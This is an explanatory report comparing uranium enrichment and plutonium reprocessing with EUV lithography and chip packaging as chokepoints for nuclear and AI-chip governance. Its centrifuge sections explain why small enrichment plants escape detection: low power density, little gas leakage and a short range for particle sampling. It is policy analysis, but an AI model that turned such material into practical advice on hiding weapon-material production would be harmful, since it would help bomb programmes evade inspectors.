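# Enrichment and fissile material compared with EUV lithography and advanced packaging as supply chokepoints

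## What is a supply chokepoint, and what is being compared?

A supply chokepoint is a production step that a manufacturer cannot do without, cannot easily replace, and can get from only a few suppliers. Nuclear weapons and frontier AI chips both depend on such steps. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope U-235, that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Few states can make it. Frontier AI chips are processors that companies install by the tens of thousands to train the most capable AI models. Making them requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the circuits, a leading-edge factory, stacked memory and a dense form of packaging, all supplied by a handful of firms.

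Governments use both sets of chokepoints to stop or slow other states' programmes. Supplier states have coordinated their nuclear export rules since the 1970s, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. A denied state is one that suppliers refuse a technology for this purpose. A chokepoint's usefulness depends on how a denied state can respond.

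A step gives suppliers much leverage only if it meets all three conditions. Uranium ore is necessary for a bomb, but deposits lie in many countries, so a refusal to sell ore does little by itself. Replaceability is a matter of degree. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note an argument that manufacturers could produce high-end chips without EUV machines, at a significant penalty in efficiency. A state building a bomb can use either enriched uranium or plutonium. The supplier condition depends on who can refuse to sell. If two firms sell the same machine, a state is cut off only if both refuse to sell to it, and their governments often make that decision for them.

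### The two production chains

The uranium route to a weapon starts with mining. A mill extracts the uranium from the ore as a powder called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas that can be enriched. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually with gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines separate the isotopes a little at a time, so a plant needs many of them. Most power reactors run on fuel of 3 to 5% U-235. Uranium at 20% or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon-grade material is about 90%. Another plant turns the enriched gas into metal, which weapon builders shape and fit into a device.

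On the plutonium route, plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor operates, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. It is then converted to metal and made into a weapon, as HEU is. Some reactor types run on natural uranium, so a state taking this route can skip enrichment.

Controls focus on enrichment and reprocessing because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, therefore concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium.

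The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch the wafer or add new material. The fab repeats this cycle to build up dozens of layers. EUV lithography prints the finest layers using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, passes 193-nanometre light through water and prints coarser patterns. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a number such as 7 nm or 3 nm, which no longer matches any measured size on the chip.

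Memory is made on separate production lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins processor dies and HBM in one dense unit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, sells its version as CoWoS. The packaged chips are then tested, assembled into servers and sent to a data centre. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describe the steps from HBM and processor fabrication to server assembly as a good place to start monitoring, with EUV machines as a key input.

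On the uranium route, one material moves from plant to plant and gets closer to weapon use as it is processed. The chip supply chain instead combines separate products, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay processors that a fab has already finished.

Nuclear steps can also be matched to chip steps in more than one way. Sastry and colleagues pair enrichment with AI training, because enrichment turns yellowcake into low or highly enriched uranium and training turns computation into a model below or above some level of capability. They add in a footnote that a chip then resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, because chips process the data that passes through them. The nuclear counterpart of an EUV machine would then be a tool for making centrifuges. For questions of supply, it is simpler and more useful to pair chips with fissile material,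 as the products that suppliers want to withhold, and fabs with enrichment plants, as the capacity to make more of them.

The difference between a product and the capacity to make it matters in practice. The draft treaty's notes include a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips among member states, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. According to the notes, AI chips typically last only a few years, while a country that built up its own chip industry and then left the agreement could keep producing chips for many more. A stock of HEU, by contrast, does not go out of date, so a single successful production run can matter for decades.

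### Narrowness, durability and monitoring

Three tests allow a comparison of steps as unlike as a centrifuge hall and a packaging line.

Narrowness is the number of independent holders of a step, where a holder is a state or firm that can supply the step or refuse to. Only independent holders count, because a state refused by one firm may find no real alternative in a second firm that relies on the same upstream supplier or answers to the same government.

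Durability is how long a step can hold back a determined state with money, measured from when suppliers refuse to sell until the state has a working replacement at a useful scale. Opinions differ sharply on the durability of chip chokepoints. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for four governing institutions, argues that the concentration of chip supply is unlikely to change for the foreseeable future because it took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. The two positions are compatible if the delay is long, so the length of the delay needs its own estimate.

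Ease of monitoring means how easily an outsider can count and locate an item. Nuclear material has an advantage because uranium and plutonium are relatively rare and emit radiation. Baker adds that making weapon-grade uranium with centrifuges scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. Chips give off nothing comparable, but they come from a small number of factories that can be watched. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its case for tracking new chips on that concentration, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking would become substantially harder if supply spread out. Monitoring chips therefore depends more on concentrated supply than monitoring uranium does.

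A step can do well on one test and badly on another. A step that depends on a machine with only one maker is as narrow as possible, but it won't last as a barrier if a rich state could copy the machine in three years. A technology that a dozen others already have may still be out of reach for a state that lacks the engineers to build it.

### Who drew the comparison

Baker (Stanford University, 2023) compared the two supply chains in an appendix to a study of how states verify nuclear treaties. Baker wrote that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are relatively decentralised, although both chains contain hard steps. The study's main finding was that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware would shrink to levels that states had already managed in nuclear arms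 control. One difference Baker listed is that states negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, whereas some of the risks from AI were still speculative.

The fullest statement came in February 2024 from Sastry, Heim and 17 co-authors at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that computing power, or compute, is the easiest input to AI to govern. Large installations are detectable, owners can exclude others from using chips, anyone can count and measure the hardware, and a very concentrated supply chain produces it. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are very easy to copy. The argument establishes that governments can use compute to govern AI today, but not how long they will be able to do so, because none of the four properties has a time scale. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could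 change.

An appendix to the paper calls the likeness to uranium "suggestive" because each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip chain have only one. The 2025 proposal for four institutions repeats this count and infers that chips are arguably easier to monitor and secure than fissile material. The count does not fully support that inference. Dual-use goods also have ordinary industrial uses, so they probably have more makers than equipment built solely for enrichment. The count also measures how many firms make a component, not how many states can run an enrichment plant.

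*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the nuclear analogy to military strategy. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, it adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power refrains from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack the infrastructure behind it. The strategy also includes strengthening American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, partly by securing computing hardware. It matters whom a chokepoint is meant to stop, because a barrier that permanently stops a criminal or terrorist group, which has no industrial base, may only delay a large state.

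Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The comparison of supply steps is one part of this literature and appears mainly in the work on strategy and on agreements, where scholars treat control of chips as a counterpart to control of fissile material. Hatz's main finding is that most of what scholars get from the analogy does not depend on close similarity between the two domains. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan (the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy), and use the radical plans of the 1940s to widen the range of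 policies that people will discuss. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, which probably left out some of the analogy's critics. The review is therefore better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of how many accept it.

### The objection that AI is not like a bomb

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reject the analogy. They were responding to technology leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had cited the IAEA as a model. They describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They argue that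 plutonium and enriched uranium meet that requirement but nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but reports describe large-scale smuggling of Nvidia processors to China, and Horowitz and Kahn consider the dominance of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States "temporary" because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up.

Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while the most consequential use of nuclear technology is a weapon. They also argue that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

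Much of this concerns what AI is for and how governments should regulate it, and a comparison of supply steps can leave both questions open. Whether a state denied access would find it harder to replace ASML's machines or to build centrifuges depends on factories, tools and engineers, regardless of whether the chips run a chatbot or a weapon. Hatz argues more broadly, against critics who stress the differences between AI and nuclear technology, that learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful and requires comparing the two.

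The claim about excludable inputs concerns supply, so it bears on the comparison, but it is shaky on the nuclear side. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". But enriched uranium and plutonium are industrial products, and they are scarce because they are hard to make and because suppliers and inspectors keep watch. Advanced chips are scarce for broadly similar reasons. The smuggling reports show that finished chips leak across borders, but they are weaker evidence about EUV machines, which ASML sells in small numbers to a few customers.

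The objection is stronger when it concerns time. If the concentration of chip supply is temporary, its usefulness as a chokepoint depends on how long it lasts. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, while better algorithms keep lowering the number of chips that a given AI capability requires. Sastry and colleagues concede that such progress will erode many controls on compute. They also point out that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, other people can run the model without the hardware that trained it. A state denied chips can then gain the capability even though the chokepoint still holds, a problem with no obvious nuclear parallel.

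## How narrow is the route to fissile material?

Wood, Glaser and Kemp, like Baker, call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon (*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, 2008). A state can work out or steal a design once and use it for every later bomb, but each bomb needs its own kilograms of uranium or plutonium, made in an industrial plant. Even advanced thermonuclear weapons depend on fissile material, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

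After a state obtains fissile material, it still has to assemble warheads and make them work on missiles. SIPRI estimates that North Korea might have produced enough material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled only about 60. There is no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile.

A denied state can rarely get fissile material ready-made. At the start of 2025 the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. This expert group also compiles SIPRI's tables, so SIPRI's figures are not an independent check. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU is in weapons or available for them, and states without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 tonnes. Large thefts seem to be very rare.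 Israel may have illicitly obtained about 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium from the United States in or before 1965, but most states that wanted a bomb have had to produce their own material.

### How enrichment works

U-235 and U-238 are forms of the same element and behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass. Their masses differ by only 1.27%, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. The plant therefore sends uranium gas through a series of stages.

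Each stage splits the gas into one stream with slightly more U-235 and another with slightly less. The richer stream moves on to the next stage, and the poorer one goes back to the stage before. Adding stages raises the final enrichment, while adding machines side by side raises the output. Engineers call the whole arrangement a cascade. They measure the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU) and rate a plant by how many it can deliver in a year. Enriching a year's fuel for a typical large power reactor takes about 140,000 SWU.

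Gaseous diffusion was the main method for decades. Compressors push the gas against a porous membrane, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often than the heavier ones. The gain per stage is so small that a diffusion plant needs about 1,400 stages to make ordinary reactor fuel. Each stage has its own compressor and a heat exchanger to remove the heat from compression.

A gas centrifuge spins the gas very fast, which concentrates the heavier molecules near the outer wall and the lighter ones near the centre. One centrifuge handles much less gas than a diffusion stage but separates it far better. A centrifuge plant for reactor fuel may need only 10 to 20 stages, each with many machines working in parallel.

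Scientists understood how a centrifuge could separate isotopes long before anyone could build a reliable one. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested the method in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first reported success, with chlorine, in 1934. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, tried to apply Beams's work to uranium. By autumn 1942, according to a Department of Energy history, his experimental centrifuge achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, and a full-scale model built by Westinghouse kept breaking down. In November 1942 the project's Military Policy Committee approved full-scale plants using diffusion and an electromagnetic method rather than centrifuges. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, describes diffusion as highly expensive but more certain.

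Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, made the breakthrough by developing a centrifuge that could run reliably. After his release in 1956, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work in Virginia, which led to new machines in the United States and Europe. By early 1960, policymakers in Washington had recognised that the centrifuge could help more countries get the bomb.

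Industry took much longer to switch from diffusion to centrifuges. The last large diffusion plants, in France and the United States, closed in 2012 and 2013. The World Nuclear Association says all operating plants now use centrifuges, but SIPRI still lists one diffusion plant in China as operating and another in Argentina as uncertain.

### Why a centrifuge plant is easier to hide

Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, and a modern centrifuge plant uses 40 to 50. The old diffusion plant at Tricastin in France took most of the output of four large reactors next door. At 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would have needed about 3,000 megawatts to run at its full capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year. The centrifuge plant that replaced it has a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year and would need about 43 megawatts at 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU.

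Diffusion plants were also enormous. The main building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was a mile long and had more than 489,000 square metres of floor space, according to Wikipedia's *K-25*. But diffusion and centrifuge plants seem to differ much less in floor space per unit of output than in electricity use. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre and a diffusion plant 10,000, according to Wood and colleagues. Combined with the electricity needed per SWU, those figures imply that either method delivers very roughly 30 to 40 SWU a year per square metre, at least with modern machines.

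The larger change was that centrifuges made smaller plants economic. A diffusion plant needs a very long chain of stages even to make a little enriched uranium, whereas an operator can add centrifuges in steps. That suits a weapon programme, which needs little capacity by commercial standards. Wood and colleagues note that a centrifuge plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could produce enough HEU for dozens of weapons a year.

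A small plant is also hard to find. It can occupy a building that looks like any other factory, and it uses about as much power per square metre as an average food-service business, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Very little gas escapes, because the gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure and a leak mainly lets air in. Centrifuge plants do scatter distinctive particles, as Baker points out, but Wood and colleagues judge that nobody could detect the traces more than a few kilometres away, so air sampling helps only when inspectors already have a location in mind.

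Iran had run its centrifuge programme in secret for more than 15 years when an opposition group exposed the Natanz site in August 2002. The plant was still under construction, so the case is evidence that a state can hide research and purchasing, but weaker evidence that it can hide a working plant. North Korea comes closer to showing that it can. Its government revealed an enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010, and SIPRI believes the country operates at least one more. IPFM (2026) reported on a new North Korean enrichment facility in June.

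### How reprocessing differs

Plutonium forms when U-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate them chemically, without sorting nearly identical atoms by weight. The basic chemistry has been public for decades, so secrecy about the method offers little protection.

The difficulty is handling the used fuel, which is so radioactive when it leaves the reactor that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. The fuel also contains little plutonium. According to SIPRI, plutonium makes up about 1% of used fuel from light-water reactors, the most common type, and about 0.4% of fuel from heavy-water or gas-cooled reactors. A tonne of heavy-water fuel yields only about 4 kg.

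A state also needs a reactor before it has anything to reprocess. That makes the plutonium route harder to hide, since a reactor is large and gives off a lot of heat. Wood and colleagues identify the centrifuge as the harder technology to detect.

A state that runs power reactors, however, already has plutonium in its used fuel. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is more than 90% the isotope Pu-239, and the plutonium in used power-reactor fuel is typically only 50 to 60%. SIPRI nevertheless considers such plutonium usable even in a first-generation weapon. The state still lacks a reprocessing plant and a way to use one without inspectors noticing.

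Controls on either route to fissile material are less effective because the other route exists. In the 1970s the United States pressed other countries not to help Pakistan with reprocessing. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment as a result.

### Who can enrich and who can reprocess

SIPRI lists significant enrichment plants in 14 states, 11 of which have at least one in operation. Four companies own almost all the capacity. The table uses SIPRI's figures for 2025 and takes the midpoint of each range for the shares.

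| Holder | Location of plants | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 29.0 | 44% |
| Urenco | Britain, Germany, Netherlands, United States | 17.5 | 27% |
| CNNC | China | 10.7–11.7 | 17% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 11% |
| All others | Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan, North Korea, Pakistan, United States | about 0.3 | 0.5% |

Rosatom and China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) are state companies, Orano is French, and Urenco is a British, Dutch and German consortium. A Rosatom executive quoted in China Daily (2025) put the company's share of the world enrichment market at nearly 40%, a little below its share of capacity.

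China's enrichment capacity is growing fastest. Hui Zhang (2026), who tracks Chinese plants through satellite images, expects it to reach about 14.4 million SWU a year by late 2026 or 2027. A further plant at Emeishan, in Sichuan province, would add 1.5 to 2 million, bringing the total close to the 17 million that the World Nuclear Association's table projected for 2030. These figures are estimates, because Zhang infers capacity partly from the experience of earlier plants, but the images show the pace of building. Construction at Emeishan started around late 2024 and appeared complete by April 2026.

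Western companies are expanding more slowly. According to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Urenco started work on a 2.1-million-SWU addition to its New Mexico plant in August 2026 and expects production to begin in 2032. Orano plans to raise its French capacity to 10 million SWU, with production from the expansion starting in 2028. It also plans to build a 7.4-million-SWU plant in Tennessee. If these projects go ahead, the four large companies will remain dominant, although several smaller American firms also want to enter the market.

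Their dominance matters to a utility that needs reactor fuel, but less to a state that wants a bomb, because commercial enrichers sell low-enriched fuel and would not knowingly enrich uranium for someone else's weapon. To judge how narrow the route is for that state, it is more useful to count everyone who has mastered the technology, including those in the table's last row. Pakistan's plant at Kahuta has an estimated capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year, which is less than 0.1% of the world total and no more than a third of what one large reactor needs. Even allowing for a second plant of unknown size, Pakistan is a tiny enricher by commercial standards, but SIPRI assumes that it has produced about 5.6 tonnes of HEU.

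Not all 14 states hold enrichment technology independently. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands share Urenco, which also owns the large plant in New Mexico. The American government regulates that plant but does not manage it, and Urenco does not give host countries access to its technology. The United States has therefore hired another company, BWXT, to build a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee, which will support the production of tritium for weapons and HEU for naval reactors. America's own centrifuge design is used only at a small plant in Ohio run by the American company Centrus.

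At most nine separate parties have an operating enrichment plant, counting Urenco as one: Russia, China, Urenco, France, the United States, Brazil, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Some started with technology from others. Russia supplied about 1.5 million SWU of China's capacity, and Pakistan began with designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from Urenco's Dutch partner. But China now builds most of its capacity with its own machines, and Urenco could not shut down Pakistan's programme today by withholding anything.

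Three more states have enrichment plants that are, or may be, idle. The status of Iran's plants has been uncertain since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Japan's plant has produced no enriched uranium since 2019, and there is no evidence of recent production at Argentina's.

Eight states operate reprocessing plants: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. France has about 60% of the design capacity, with two plants at La Hague that can each take 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year. Plants often process much less than their design capacity. Britain closed its last large plant in 2022. Japan began building one in 1993 and, after repeated delays, now plans to open it in 2027.

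Of the eight, only Israel has no enrichment plant in SIPRI's list. Together with the 11 enriching states, that makes 12 states that operate at least one of the two technologies, or at most ten separate holders. The 12 are the nine nuclear-armed states plus Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. Far fewer now make fissile material for military use. IPFM says India and Pakistan still do, believes Israel still makes plutonium, and says North Korea can produce both plutonium and HEU.

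### Does any input have a single supplier?

A state that cannot buy an enrichment plant has to build one, and suppliers can try to withhold the parts. Export controls cover high-strength materials for the rotors, power converters for the motors, vacuum equipment, and the precision machine tools that make components. Iran bought many such goods abroad between 1985 and 1997, especially in Germany and Switzerland, according to Nuclear Engineering International. These purchases make it hard to accept the Atomic Heritage Foundation's claim that a centrifuge needs no special equipment. The foundation's claim that centrifuges do not require massive capital investment is more plausible, at least for a plant far smaller than a commercial one.

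None of these classes appears to depend on one supplier. Sastry and colleagues cite a count in which even the scarcest dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has six manufacturers. Some of those firms answer to governments that coordinate their export rules, so there may be fewer independent suppliers than firms. Still, a buyer needs only one willing or careless manufacturer, or a middleman who can deceive one.

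That count leaves out complete centrifuges, which are much harder to buy. Urenco guards its designs even from countries that host its plants, and Russia keeps its technology from the foreign shareholders in its international enrichment centre. But a state denied this technology can still build weapons with older designs, as Pakistan did with copies of early European centrifuges that were far less productive than the ones Urenco uses now.

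The nuclear chokepoint is therefore a capability that several states hold separately, and no single firm sells a product that every programme needs. To keep a new state out, suppliers have to withhold many different goods at once, and existing holders have to keep their designs and experts from reaching it. Once a state can make its own centrifuges, suppliers and existing holders have little left to withhold.

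## How narrow are EUV lithography and leading-edge fabrication?

Unlike a bomb programme, every leading-edge chip factory depends on machines from a single firm. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 confirms that no other company makes EUV systems. Owning the machines is not enough to match TSMC, which still leads Samsung and Intel even though both have them.

### Why the wavelength matters

A lithography machine sends light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. Because light is a wave, there is a limit to how fine the image can be. For regular lines and spaces, the limit is:

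smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

That limit comes from the way a fine pattern scatters light. A mask with repeating lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. The optics have to catch at least two neighbouring beams, because a single beam carries no information about the spacing of the lines. The sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by wavelength / pitch, and the optics accept a total range of 2 × NA. The smallest printable pitch is therefore wavelength / (2 × NA), and half of that is 0.25 × wavelength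 / NA. An isolated line has no such hard cut-off, according to *Optical Lithography*, a field guide from the optics society SPIE. The formula limits how densely a machine can pack lines, which matters most for chips with billions of transistors.

The table shows the formula's results for three kinds of machine, at the physical limit and at a k1 of 0.30, which is demanding but more realistic. High-NA EUV is ASML's newest platform.

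| System | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | 42.9 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 12.3 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 7.4 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion machines, but it prints lines only about 3.5 times finer because EUV optics have a much smaller numerical aperture (NA). Water between the lens and the wafer raises an immersion machine's NA above 1, while EUV optics work in a vacuum.

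The tightest metal lines on TSMC's first 7 nm process have a half-pitch of about 20 nm. An immersion machine cannot print them in one exposure, but an EUV machine can. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes how engineers can lower k1 by distorting the mask pattern so that the blurred image comes out right, and by adjusting the angle of the light. Neither method gets k1 below 0.25, so a fab without EUV has to build its finest patterns from several exposures or process steps, which adds cost and more chances for error.

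### Inside an EUV machine

To make EUV light, a generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each roughly 30 micrometres wide, into a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet to make a larger target, and a much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns it into plasma. Ions in the plasma emit light at around 13.5 nm. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine, while a thin flow of hydrogen helps keep tin off the mirror.

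Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light path in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors barely reflect EUV light, so these mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, whose weak reflections add up. Each mirror still reflects at most about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3% is left, which is one reason the source has to be so powerful.

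The mirrors also have to be extremely smooth. If one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be 1 millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*. Technicians have to position each optical component to within a nanometre.

The mask is also a mirror. An absorbing material on its surface blocks the light in some places, and the rest of the mask reflects the circuit pattern into the projection optics, which shrink it fourfold on most EUV machines. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while a narrow band of light scans the pattern. The wafer stage has to line up each new layer with the ones below to within a few nanometres. ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025 notes that a change of a thousandth of a degree can matter at this precision.

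The machine must also be fast. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, or one every 16 seconds. A laboratory that printed a few fine lines with EUV light would show that the physics works but would still be far from a machine that a fab could use.

### The suppliers behind ASML

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and outside companies make most of them. Suppliers account for about 80% of ASML's bill of materials. ASML has 5,100 suppliers. Many sell things that other firms could provide, but a small number make parts that no other company makes.

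ASML's most important supplier is the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. It is the only supplier of ASML's mirrors, lenses and other critical optics, under an exclusive arrangement, and its capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. ASML writes that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business" if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for a long period. ASML has used Zeiss optics in all its lithography systems since the late 1980s, which is consistent with that warning, though companies tend to describe risks to investors in strong terms.

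The light source also depends on few suppliers. Trumpf, another German company, makes its high-power carbon dioxide laser, and ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, develops and builds the source. A state denied access to EUV machines that tried to copy a whole one would have to match Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer, as well as ASML's work integrating the parts.

ASML says many EUV parts are so complex and specialised that paying two companies to make them would be uneconomic. Its approach in many cases is "single sourcing, dual competence". The monopoly on parts is partly a result of the small market, because a second mirror maker would struggle to recover its costs with only a few dozen machines to equip each year. A government willing to lose money could fund one, but it would also need people who know how to make the mirrors.

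This network also depends on countries outside the Western alliance. ASML's systems contain magnets that use rare earth elements, and China restricted exports of some of these elements in 2025 before suspending the rules until November 2026. ASML had prepared for the restrictions and reported no material impact on its customers.

A fab that uses EUV needs other specialised equipment. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV, and Lasertec, also Japanese, is the only established seller of tools that inspect finished masks with EUV light. None of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export control list has so few makers.

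### How many machines ASML makes

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV systems in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines. ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* (2026).

ASML sold roughly 300 EUV systems from 2018 through the end of 2025. Most are probably still running, since ASML says that about 95% of all the lithography systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Stopping new sales would therefore have little effect, at least at first, on a country that already had many machines. It has much more effect on China, which has never received an EUV system.

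ASML's EUV sales came to €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. That averages about €242 million per system. The average was almost the same in the third quarter of 2026, when ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). High-NA machines cost considerably more than standard ones, so a standard machine probably costs a little less than the average.

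Output is now rising quickly. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, expected shipments of about 65 systems in 2026, according to the company's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That figure seems to exclude High-NA machines, since StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the previous quarter's call, gives it for low-NA systems only. ASML hopes to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, which would allow about 110 systems a year, starting from 65.

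Fouquet said that even this would not meet demand and that some customers were already interested in placing orders for 2029 and 2030. The shortage affects even buyers that no government is trying to stop. ASML also has little commercial reason to push for sales to a state barred from buying its machines, as long as other customers will take every one it can build.

However, capacity is growing faster than the number of machines. ASML plans to introduce a machine in 2027 that handles 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 on the best current ones. It also sells upgrades that let chipmakers process more wafers on machines they already have.

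### How long the first success took

Researchers in Japan produced early images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, and American national laboratories worked on the technology over the following decade. In 1997 Intel and other companies set up a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for the laboratories' research. ASML joined in 1999. It delivered its first research machines in 2006 and pre-production machines a few years later, but did not ship its first system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018.

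The light source was the main cause of delay. The coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of light energy, so a source with a tenth of the power takes ten times as long to expose it. Around 2011, ASML's machines had sources of about 10 W and could process only a handful of wafers an hour, while chipmakers needed more than 100. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 to speed up the work and reached 250 W in 2017, enough for about 125 wafers an hour.

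Raising EUV source power from 10 W to 250 W took about six years, even though ASML had the world's leading experts, committed customers and no export controls to overcome. Much of the gain came from hitting each tin droplet with two laser pulses, which turned more of the tin into light-emitting plasma. Engineers also had to keep the collector mirror clean and the source running around the clock. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source, which it described as the product of 25 years of engineering.

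High-NA EUV is a useful second case because it shows how long ASML took to make a major improvement to its own product, even starting with a working supply chain and much of the older machine's design. According to Fouquet, the programme started more than ten years ago, and customers are only now beginning to use the machines in volume production.

A state that tried to copy EUV would know from the start, as ASML did not, that tin droplets, two laser pulses and multilayer mirrors can work together in a commercial machine, and it could avoid some of the failed alternatives. ASML's timetable may therefore overstate how long a follower would need. But unlike ASML, the follower could not order its optics from Zeiss.

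### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon led the lithography industry in the 1980s and much of the 1990s, and both built experimental EUV machines. Neither has brought one to market, although they had better conditions for developing EUV than a state denied access to the technology would have. ASML now names them as its main rivals in DUV.

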